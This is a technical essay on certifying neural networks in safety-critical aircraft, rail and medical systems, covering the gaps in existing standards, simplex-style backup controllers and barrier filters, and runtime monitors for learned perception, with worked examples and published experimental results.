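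DO-178C allows an applicant to offer service history as evidence, but a good record in service doesn't avoid these difficulties. For industrial devices, Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to reach that total. The hours have to come from similar environments, and a software upgrade can make them invalid. The faulty shutdown could build up a perfect record in plants where the pressure never goes above 19 bar. Ordinary software can also fail outside its past conditions, but engineers can read its code to see which conditions matter, and they can't do that for a camera network.

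Separating functions of different criticality works better. On a shared computer, engineers have to stop a less critical program from corrupting a more critical one's memory or using up its processor time. The draft published as IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) has an annex on techniques for achieving this separation, which it calls spatial and temporal independence. A frozen network can stay within these limits because it can use a fixed amount of memory and perform the same calculations each time.

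Functions that share a network are hard to separate. If one network looks for people on the track and also reads station signs for passenger information, both functions may depend on the same parameters. Engineers can't treat the sign reading as less critical, because retraining it could make the network worse at finding people. Using two networks avoids this but takes more computing power. Partitioning also doesn't stop a network from sending a wrong answer through a permitted connection.

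### What the standards contain on AI

All four standards contain requirements that a neural network can meet without providing the intended benefit. None of the standards forbids neural networks outright, but some discourage a form of AI by name, and others don't mention AI.

| Standard | Discouraged by name | Silent on | Can be met while missing the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Nothing | Training data and learned parameters | Structural coverage |
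| EN 50128 | AI fault correction, from SIL 1 | Networks that perform the function itself | Code coverage |
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | AI fault correction, from SIL 2 | Networks that perform the function itself | Code coverage |
| IEC 62304 | Nothing | Training data and learned parameters | Detailed design and unit verification |

DO-178C doesn't address neural networks, but its objectives still apply to them. Above DAL D, these include traceability and review objectives that a network can't meet in the ordinary way. Dmitriev and colleagues found that developers can meet every objective at DAL D, mainly because the problematic ones don't apply at that level.

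People often cite IEC 61508-3 as banning AI because of an entry in its table of software architecture techniques, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". A 1997 draft of the first edition from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) grades this technique "---" (no recommendation for or against) at SIL 1 and "NR" (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the same grades for the 2010 edition.

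Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition doesn't permit AI. That seems too strong, because by Lundteigen's own account "not recommended" means that the standard strongly advises against a technique and that anyone who uses it should justify doing so. The entry for AI also appears among methods for coping with faults, such as error-detecting codes and graceful degradation, so it most naturally refers only to AI that corrects faults in a running system. The accompanying description, as Analog Devices quotes it, even says that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

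The entry is also old, dating from 1997. Much early AI consisted of symbolic, rule-based programs, and Ladkin notes that the usual verification methods mostly work for these. The entry may therefore discourage a kind of AI that engineers can largely check, while the standard contains nothing specific about AI that is harder to verify. An assessor will probably still apply the entry to any neural network, and the developer will have to argue that it doesn't apply.

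Lundteigen's other objections to AI are more substantial. It is hard to show that a trained model has a correct specification, is free from design faults, is simple and behaves predictably, which are among the properties the standard lists for safety software. These problems would remain even if the committee deleted the entry on AI.

A third edition is close. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC (2026) lists a clarification of the scope on artificial intelligence among the changes. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers AI in class I, which can comply with the existing standards, and class II, which can't fully comply but for which suitable methods are available. Class II must also meet the requirements in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

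The railway standard EN 50128 has the same entry on AI fault correction but is slightly stricter, grading it "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. EN 50716 also grades techniques by integrity level.

IEC 62304 is probably the easiest of the existing standards for a network to meet formally. It places medical software in class A, B or C according to the harm it could do. Class C software needs a detailed design for each unit, but the manufacturer sets many of the acceptance criteria, and the standard prescribes no measure of code coverage. A manufacturer could document the network's layers as its detailed design, check that the arithmetic is correct, and comply without learning much about whether the network recognises a tumour. The standard also requires manufacturers to review any published list of known faults in software of unknown provenance, a category that could include a downloaded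 pre-trained network. Such a list can be informative for a conventional software library, but a network's supplier may not know which images the network gets wrong.

### How much of the old framework still applies

These gaps arguably affect only a small part of the work. Hazard analysis starts from the effects of a failure, and a wrong pitch angle is just as dangerous whether a formula or a network produced it. Engineers can therefore assign integrity levels, draw fault trees and look for common causes of failure as before. Dmitriev and colleagues find that DO-178C's objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and certification liaison are largely independent of the technology, and that developers can meet them for a network at any level. The operating system and drivers around the network are conventional software, so DO-178C applies to them unchanged.

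The Bureau of Indian Standards report goes through the tables of IEC 61508-3 for class I AI only, and judges most of the techniques applicable. It puts a car's camera network in class II, so its review is weaker evidence that the techniques apply to such a network.

The argument is right about the system-level work, and a neural network does not make the whole approval process obsolete. But the system-level work takes one of its inputs from the software standard. A fault tree may show that an aircraft is safe if a function meets DAL A. For conventional software, engineers then rely on the requirements, reviews and tests to justify treating the function as good enough. The two-neuron shutdown can achieve the highest grade of code coverage and still contain a fatal fault, so the same activities justify much less for a network.

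Engineers can use the existing standards to determine how reliable a network has to be, but the standards offer few ways to find out how reliable it is. They do let engineers relax the requirement by placing conventional equipment between the network and the harm it could cause.

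## Keeping the old controller as a backup: the simplex architecture

In an approved system, the existing controller is a good candidate for that conventional equipment. In the *simplex architecture*, a learned controller (the *advanced controller*) takes over the job, and the old one (the *baseline controller*) stays installed as a backup. A switch between them checks the state of the system at short intervals and returns control to the baseline controller before the advanced controller can cause harm.

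Engineers introduced the simplex architecture so that they could safely upgrade control systems in operation, according to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement without machine learning. A sophisticated controller developed for the aircraft normally flies it, and a secondary controller based on the older 747 is the backup.

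The main attraction is that the safety argument depends on the switch and the old controller, and hardly at all on the network, so engineers don't have to trace the network's parameters to requirements. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety proof gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. A company can therefore retrain its network without redoing this part of the argument.

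### The recoverable set and the switching condition

A switch that waits until the system breaks a safety rule is useless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. Engineers therefore distinguish three sets of states:

- The *constraint set* contains all the states in which the system obeys the safety rule at this moment. The car is still in it.
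- A *safe set* is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves under a given controller.
- The *recoverable set* is the largest safe set of the baseline controller. From any state in it, the baseline can keep the system within the rule indefinitely.

Write R for the recoverable set, x for the current state, and f(x, u) for the state at the next decision if the system carries out command u. The switch accepts the learned controller's command only if

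f(x, u) is in R

and otherwise lets the baseline act.

The proof assumes that the system starts in R. The switch accepts a command only after checking that the system will be in R at the next decision. If the switch rejects the command, the baseline acts, and by the definition of R the system stays in R. The baseline can therefore still recover at the next decision and at every later one, so the system never breaks the rule. The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller's commands are random.

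Engineers also have to make sure the system stays safe between decisions. This is easy for a train moving forwards, because if it hasn't reached a signal by the next decision, it can't have passed it earlier. But an aircraft could cut across the corner of a forbidden zone and be outside it again by the next decision.

The proof also assumes that R is known, but somebody has to work it out. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers simply assume a verified baseline and a correct switch, and warn that all the guarantees are lost without this verification. An old controller may have been approved without this work, since nobody needed to know every state from which it could recover.

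### A train approaching a red signal

Suppose a railway company has an approved automatic driving system and adds a learned controller that saves energy. Conventional equipment supplies the train's speed and its distance from the next red signal. The train is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The old controller brakes at 0.8 m/s², but the brakes take effect 1 second after the command. The switch chooses between the two controllers every 0.5 seconds, and the motors can accelerate the train at up to 0.5 m/s².

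If the old controller took over immediately, the train would cover 30 m during the delay and 30² / (2 × 0.8) = 562.5 m while braking. So at this speed, the train is in the recoverable set if it is at least 592.5 m from the signal.

The switch has to act earlier than that. Once it has let the learned controller continue, it can't intervene for half a second, and in the worst case the learned controller applies full power for all of that time:

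| Stage | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full power until the next decision | 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² | 15.1 m |
| Brake delay, now at 30.25 m/s | 30.25 × 1 | 30.2 m |
| Braking | 30.25² / (2 × 0.8) | 571.9 m |
| Total | | 617.2 m |

So the switch must act when the train is about 617 m from the signal. Suppose the train is at 617.3 m and the switch leaves the learned controller in control for another half second. If the learned controller applies full power, the train is then 602.2 m from the signal and moving at 30.25 m/s, and the old controller needs 602.2 m to stop it. The train stops only a few centimetres short of the signal, so a real design would add a margin.

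For other speeds v, the same steps give a switching distance of about 0.625v² + 1.81v + 0.35 metres. This distance is quite sensitive to the assumptions. The last column of the next table shows how fast the learned controller may still drive when the train is 617 m from the signal.

| Assumption | Switching distance at 30 m/s | Speed allowed at 617 m |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 617 m | 30.0 m/s |
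| Motors keep pulling during the brake delay | 637 m | 29.5 m/s |
| Brake delay of 2 s | 647 m | 29.2 m/s |
| A decision every 2 s | 693 m | 28.1 m/s |
| Braking at 0.6 m/s² | 808 m | 26.1 m/s |

Caution about the brakes has the largest effect on when the old controller takes over. If the company allows for wet leaves by assuming a braking rate of 0.6 m/s², the old controller takes over 191 m earlier, even on dry days. It can take over somewhat later if the switch uses the learned controller's actual command instead of assuming full power. If that command is to coast for the next half second, the train needs 607.5 m to stop.

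Tools that compute recoverable sets for complicated systems overestimate the range of states the system might reach, so the set is too small and the switch intervenes needlessly. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem by enlarging the set during operation. After an intervention, their program tries to prove that the backup could have recovered from the state the learned controller was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the switch allows that state in future. If it fails, the program looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the system back, and adds it to the backup. They tested this on a model of a racing car. On a certified train, the switch and the backup would both change after approval, which would remove part of simplex's appeal.

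### Doing without a verified baseline

Sometimes the old controller works well but is too complicated for anyone to compute its recoverable set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it. Their switch always keeps a complete backup plan in memory, and each decision goes as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
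2. The baseline proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition that is safe forever.
3. The switch simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the switch stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the switch carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

The first theorem guarantees that the system stays safe whatever either controller does, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the switch accepts only safe plans. A switch that rejected everything would also meet this standard, so a second theorem covers when the learned controller keeps control. It stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to recover and the baseline and the switch always find that way.

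One test of black-box simplex used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The baseline consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that has mostly been analysed with two aircraft at a time. The first stored plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two come within 175 feet of each other, while black-box simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone turned the aircraft much further off course, keeping them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under black-box simplex. Black-box simplex also got 15 aircraft across the circle with a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet.

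These results are impressive given that both controllers give unsafe commands. However, the simulation ran at about 55 times real time per aircraft on a laptop. Simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would therefore take about 16 seconds, and the design requires a decision every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe, because they follow the stored plan when an answer is late, but the learned controller would seldom be in charge. A practical version needs faster or parallel computing. It also needs an accurate model of the aircraft, so the owner spends less effort verifying the baseline but has to validate the model.

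### Switching back, and retraining

In the original design, when the backup takes over, the learned controller stays off until somebody re-enables it. This is simple to assess, but one takeover early in the day loses the energy savings for the rest of the day.

Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the switching condition allows causes a different problem, because control can then pass back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the old controller takes over 617 m from the signal and the brakes achieve 1.0 m/s² instead of the assumed 0.8. The train slows faster than calculated, and after about three and a half seconds of braking, at just under 27 m/s, the condition allows the learned controller to take over again. If that controller applies power, the switch soon returns control to the old one. The passengers feel every change, and the brakes wear faster.

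*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two rules to prevent this. The switch can simulate the learned controller's future behaviour and return control to it only if no new intervention would follow, or it can wait until the system is well clear of the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the ordinary condition still applies at every decision.

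The network is also retrained while the baseline is in control. It continues to propose commands, which the system doesn't carry out, and training penalises those that would have triggered the switch. In one test, a simulated rover drove towards a target between obstacles, with a baseline that used the same braking formula as the train. The system switched to the baseline in 456 of 10,000 runs. The network was then run without the baseline from the same 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs that would have triggered the switch fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

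The artificial pancreas, which measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin, was a harder case. An overdose can push glucose dangerously low, and the controller can't remove insulin once it has been delivered. The baseline can only turn the pump off, so the switch has to act while the amount of insulin already in the body is still harmless. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The switch intervened in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate comparison without the switch, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained network in none.

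The patient was a linear mathematical model, and both controllers received its complete state, which no real glucose sensor provides. The guarantee also covers only low glucose. Turning the pump off doesn't correct high glucose, and a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

A network that is retrained in service is no longer a frozen model. An owner who wants to keep it frozen can get most of the benefit by recording the interventions, retraining the network offline and installing the result as a new version. The proof covers both versions because it doesn't depend on what the network does.

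### Adjusting the command instead of switching

A switch chooses between two controllers, so the change can be abrupt. A *control barrier filter* instead adjusts the learned controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. It needs a function h that is zero at the edge of a safe set and positive inside it. For the train, if we ignore the brake delay, h can be the spare distance:

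h = distance to the signal − v² / (2 × 0.8)

The filter doesn't let h shrink faster than a fixed proportion γ of its current value per second. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinking also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. For an acceleration u, this works out as

u ≤ 0.8 × (γh / v − 1)

When the train has no spare distance, the limit is −0.8 m/s², which is full braking. Further out, the filter only reduces power. At 30 m/s with γ = 0.1 per second, it prevents any acceleration once the train is within 862.5 m of the signal. With γ = 0.5 per second, that distance falls to 622.5 m, which gives the learned controller more freedom but makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

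The proof requires that some available command always satisfies the limit. The train meets this requirement because its brakes can deliver 0.8 m/s². For systems with many variables, Hobbs and colleagues regard finding a large enough safe set as the main difficulty. They describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on its small robots over the internet. A barrier filter prevents collisions, so the staff don't have to check each program.

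The simplest version of the filter doesn't use the old controller, so the owner of a legacy system gets less value from the existing approval and has to justify new optimisation software. However, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when the filter finds no permitted command, and the old controller could do that job.

### Letting the safety layer use the model's outputs

Designers normally keep the switch from using the learned component's outputs. Otherwise, a fault in the component could disable the protection against that fault. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues argued in *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026) that this rule is stricter than necessary.

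They started from an earlier design for cars, in which a conventional algorithm searches laser measurements for obstacles and stops the car if the driving network has missed one. Geometry guarantees that the algorithm detects obstacles above a certain height at a given distance. It doesn't know where the lanes are, though, so it also brakes for objects beside the car's path. The new design takes the lane boundaries from the network. Its conditions depend on how the borrowed output relates to the function under protection, here obstacle detection:

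| Borrowed output | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither output feeds the other | Lane boundaries | Yes |
| Upstream: it feeds the obstacle detector | Image preprocessing | No, since one fault could mislead both the detector and its protection |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Planned route | Excluded, since it would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

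In simulation, the network was made to miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected network crashed in all ten runs, and neither protected design crashed. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the earlier design completed only one run in ten because it kept stopping, and the new design completed seven.

Before overriding a command, the safety layer can also send information back to the driving software, identifying the limit the command breaks and requesting a new command. In a different simulator, this allowed 29 of 39 runs to finish without an emergency stop. This half of the proposal is easier to accept because the safety layer checks the new command as strictly as the first.

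The borrowed lane boundaries are more questionable. The guarantee covers failures of obstacle detection only when lane detection works. The paper treats this limit as harmless because a car that misreads its lane is in danger anyway, but when both fail, the danger can be greater in the new design than in the earlier one. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error leads to wrong driving by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so when nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both fail, the probability of wrong driving is f₁ in the earlier design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ in the new one. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, it rises from 10% to about 50%, although the paper calls the difference marginal.

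Simultaneous failures may not be rare, either. In the experiment, the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections came from the same network. They count as independent because neither takes input from the other, but glare or fog could spoil both, which would be a common-cause failure. The conditions should also require that the two functions share no likely cause of failure. The simulations also assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors.

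### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The evidence from service comes mainly from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects against human error and which F-16 fighters began to carry in autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a simplex system with the pilot as the advanced controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

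The baseline is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a buffer of the terrain, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear.

Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". This order proved critical to acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it was too late to recover. They also designed it not to intervene during landing or refuelling, or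 when a supporting subsystem fails. A faulty navigation unit might otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

Auto GCAS shows that a simple, well-understood backup can rescue an aircraft when its main controller, the pilot, can't be verified and has stopped working altogether. It is weaker evidence for learned controllers. Pilots rarely fly at the ground, but a network trained to save time or fuel may operate close to the switching boundary on every trip. Auto GCAS can also stand down after a fault only because a pilot is normally still there. With a learned controller, the switch must instead hand over to the baseline when its inputs may be wrong. The system's 98% reliability gave test pilots confidence, but a switch that failed in one case out of 50 would be far too unreliable to make an unverified controller acceptable.

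Aviation also has a standard for this kind of design, F3269, which ASTM International published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify conventionally. The 2021 edition applies to aircraft systems more generally and leaves room for filters as well as switches. The standard allows for several recovery functions under one switch, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. The switch has to choose between them when two dangers arise together. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might enter a no-fly zone to avoid a hill.

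F3269 gives an applicant a recognised architecture to cite, but the applicant still has to prove that its own switch and recovery functions work. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report for the FAA published in June 2026, assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk, alongside contingency planning, but still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. On this view, developers must still assure the network itself, even with a good backup. Hobbs and colleagues agree that some confidence in the advanced controller remains necessary.

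### Where the backup can fail

A system may have no state that stays safe indefinitely. A stopped train is usually safe, but not in a burning tunnel. An aircraft can't stop, and it can circle only while it has fuel, so "safe forever" means safe until somebody takes over or it lands. The insulin pump has the same difficulty. The owner therefore has to state how long the fallback remains safe and what happens afterwards. Process plants commonly have independent shutdown systems for this purpose.

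The old controller's approval covers the situations that arise when it drives the train itself. A learned controller may hand over the train at a higher speed, closer to the signal or halfway through a manoeuvre. The engineers therefore have to show that the old controller can recover from every state in which it might take over, or restrict the learned controller to states that the approval already covers. The old controller may also develop faults that stay hidden until the train needs it, whereas a fault showed up quickly when it drove every day. Running it in parallel with the learned controller and giving it control at regular intervals would reveal many such faults.

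Two controllers on one computer need the separation of memory and processor time described earlier. Mehmood and colleagues suggest dedicated hardware for the untrusted controllers and a time limit after which the switch stops waiting for them. Even on separate computers, a fault in a shared power supply or speed sensor can affect both controllers.

**The switch itself.** Suppose the learned controller gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours on average. If the switch fails unnoticed, an accident will follow about 100 hours later, so the accident rate is almost equal to the switch's failure rate. The switch and the baseline behind it must therefore meet the full target for the function, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour if an accident would destroy an airliner.

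The requirement is looser if dangerous commands are rare. If they come once in ten years and engineers test the switch every month, the accident rate is about 1/240 of the switch's failure rate, because engineers usually find the fault before a dangerous command arrives. But the owner can claim this only after showing how often the learned controller issues dangerous commands, and simplex was attractive largely because nobody had to know that. The switch also adds cost, parts that can fail and a target for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against simplex where a simple controller would meet the requirements.

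The proof assumes that the switch receives accurate measurements of the system's state. Suppose the train's instruments read 30 m/s when it is doing 31. The switch hands control to the old controller 617 m before the signal, but the train may need 657 m to stop, so it can pass the signal by 40 m.

Engineers can allow for sensor errors of known size. Mehmood and colleagues did this for a group of simulated robots by calculating every position each robot might occupy, given the possible errors in its measured position and speed. The calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds, although the range of positions grew the further ahead they predicted. This method works for a wheel sensor whose maker can state its largest error, but not when the distance comes from a neural network that looks for people on the track. If the network misses a person, the switch treats the line as clear and leaves the learned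 controller in charge, so the train also needs a way to detect perception errors.

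## Runtime monitors for learned perception

In the simplex architecture, the switch can overrule a learned controller because conventional instruments measure the train's speed and position. A perception network usually has no such reference. If another instrument could reliably detect a person on the track, the train wouldn't need the network. Even afterwards, it can be hard to establish whether the network was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that the correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so operators use changes in the data as a rough substitute.

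A runtime monitor for perception therefore has to look for indirect signs of error:

| What the monitor checks | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Position, time and weather from other instruments | Inside or outside the operational design domain | Errors in permitted conditions |
| Familiarity | The image, or the network's internal values | Distance from the training data | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
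| Uncertainty | The network's scores or error estimates | A level of confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Consistency | Successive outputs, or a second sensor | Size of the disagreement | Errors that persist or affect both sensors |
| Plausibility | The output and a map or physical limits | Size of the misfit | Errors that happen to fit the map |

Monitors cannot check some safety properties. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a property may depend on hidden physical states or on the future, or take too long to evaluate.

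### Operating conditions and unfamiliar images

A monitor for the operational design domain compares readings from other instruments with fixed limits. For a landing aid, it might check that the aircraft is within three nautical miles of the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such monitors are sets of rules, which engineers can verify and certify. However, some conditions, such as fog or glare, may have no instrument to measure them.

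Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest version measures a few properties of each image, such as brightness, and raises an alarm if one falls outside the range seen in training. More elaborate versions use the network's *features*, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before its final answer. The developers record the features of the training images, which form a cluster for each class of object. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a new image's features are more than a set distance from the nearest cluster.

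This works only if the network computes features that distinguish the unfamiliar object. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. When the monitor compared a random dog with a random familiar image, it rated the dog as less familiar 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

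The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. A monitor that treated images as unfamiliar from the first step would reject many that the network still gets right. Networks also make mistakes on familiar images, and an ideal detector of unfamiliar images would accept all of those images. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. In their experiments, good scores at detecting unfamiliar data gave a false impression of safety and didn't identify the monitor that was best at catching errors.

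### The network's own uncertainty

A network that classifies objects normally gives each class a score, and the scores add up to 1. A monitor can reject any answer whose top score is below, say, 0.9. But a low top score mostly indicates that two known classes are hard to tell apart. As Li and colleagues explain, a network trained on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane with high confidence if the image contains features that separate cats from dogs.

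A network that measures positions can also estimate its own error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained one to find the four corners of a runway and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalised errors that were large relative to the stated deviation. It also penalised large deviations, so the network couldn't avoid the first penalty simply by inflating them. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds similar estimates to an existing type of network and discards corners that are too uncertain.

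These estimates can be quite accurate on images like those used in development. Valentin and colleagues warn that on unfamiliar images the network may be very confident and badly wrong, so they added a check based on the known shape of the runway.

### Checking the answer against the runway

The check comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to spot a faulty satellite signal:

1. The network gives the pixel positions of the four corners and their standard deviations.
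2. A conventional program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, using the real runway's surveyed coordinates.
3. The program calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position.
4. It divides each remaining difference by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for having fitted the position to the same data.

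Four corners give eight coordinates. Estimating the aircraft's position and orientation uses six degrees of freedom, which leaves two for the check. If the network's errors follow the stated deviations, the total exceeds a threshold T by chance with probability e^(−T/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the total was large and the program rejected the image. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into their validation images, the totals were clearly separate from the normal ones, which is a good result but covers only one kind of error.

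The check also depends on the network's own estimates. Valentin and colleagues found the estimated deviations slightly too small and suggested enlarging them by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms would give about 4%. They consider it safer to make the deviations too large than too small, because this keeps the check sensitive. Under the formula, however, larger deviations make every total smaller, so the check misses more faults.

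A larger weakness is that the check can miss errors that affect all the corners together. If the network marks the corners of an identical parallel runway, the fit is perfect but the aircraft's calculated position is wrong. Comparison with satellite navigation would probably reveal that error. Discarding uncertain corners also weakens the check, because three corners give only six numbers, all of which are needed to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. A system that both discards uncertain corners and checks the fit needs more landmarks than the four corners.

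A monitor can check without a map whether perception outputs are consistent over time. It can flag a person on the track who disappears for a tenth of a second and returns, or an aircraft's measured position that changes faster than the aircraft can move. This check misses errors that persist from one image to the next. A second sensor helps catch those errors if it works on a different principle from the camera, as a laser scanner does.

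### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three of these approaches together on vision-based landing. Their framework has separate monitors for images outside the operational design domain, images inside it that are unlike the training data, and familiar images that the network still gets wrong.

The images came from LARD, a public dataset of runways seen on approach. Dario and colleagues kept the 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images that fell within the approach path they had specified. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70% (the shared area divided by the combined area). By this strict standard, it was wrong on about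 20% of the images.

The conditions monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path. The familiarity monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-error monitor used boxes enclosing the network's internal values for correct detections in training, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside them.

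The metrics come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the simplified form used here, *safety gain* is the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. *Residual hazard* is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and *availability cost* is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column of the table follows from the others.

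| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was wrong on nearly 18% of the images that all three accepted. Only the model-error monitor did clearly better than chance on its own, catching about 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

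Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gains would also nearly add up if the monitors rejected images at random. However, the conditions monitor is meant to enforce limits, not to find errors, and the researchers chose simple methods to illustrate the framework. They also say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

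The familiarity monitor did much better on images that the researchers had corrupted. With the strongest electronic noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor rejected every one, while the model-error monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. In the thickest artificial fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the familiarity monitor rejected 95% of them. That is arguably correct, because the operational design domain excluded fog and the conditions monitor had no weather data to enforce this. With a medium frosted-glass blur, however, the network was wrong on 39% of images and the familiarity monitor caught only about 16% of those errors. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for designing and evaluating such monitors, is motivated by the problem that a monitor that performs well on one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another.

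### Following the runway centreline

A NASA project shows how several kinds of rules can work together in one monitor. The monitored system steers an unmanned aircraft along the runway on the ground. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline, and a simple conventional controller does the steering. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) uses simulation to map the conditions in which the system works, then turns the results into rules for the monitor.

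The developers trained the network only on images taken at 9 am. It did well in the morning and better around noon, but after 2 pm the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. The monitor therefore allows operation only between 9 am and 2.30 pm, though that cutoff still seems half an hour too late.

The R2U2 monitor evaluates its rules about once a second. They are written in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how long or in what order things happen. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing further right for longer than a set time, such as 10 seconds. Other rules cover the camera's brightness and focus, dirt on the lens, and network outputs that freeze or jump.

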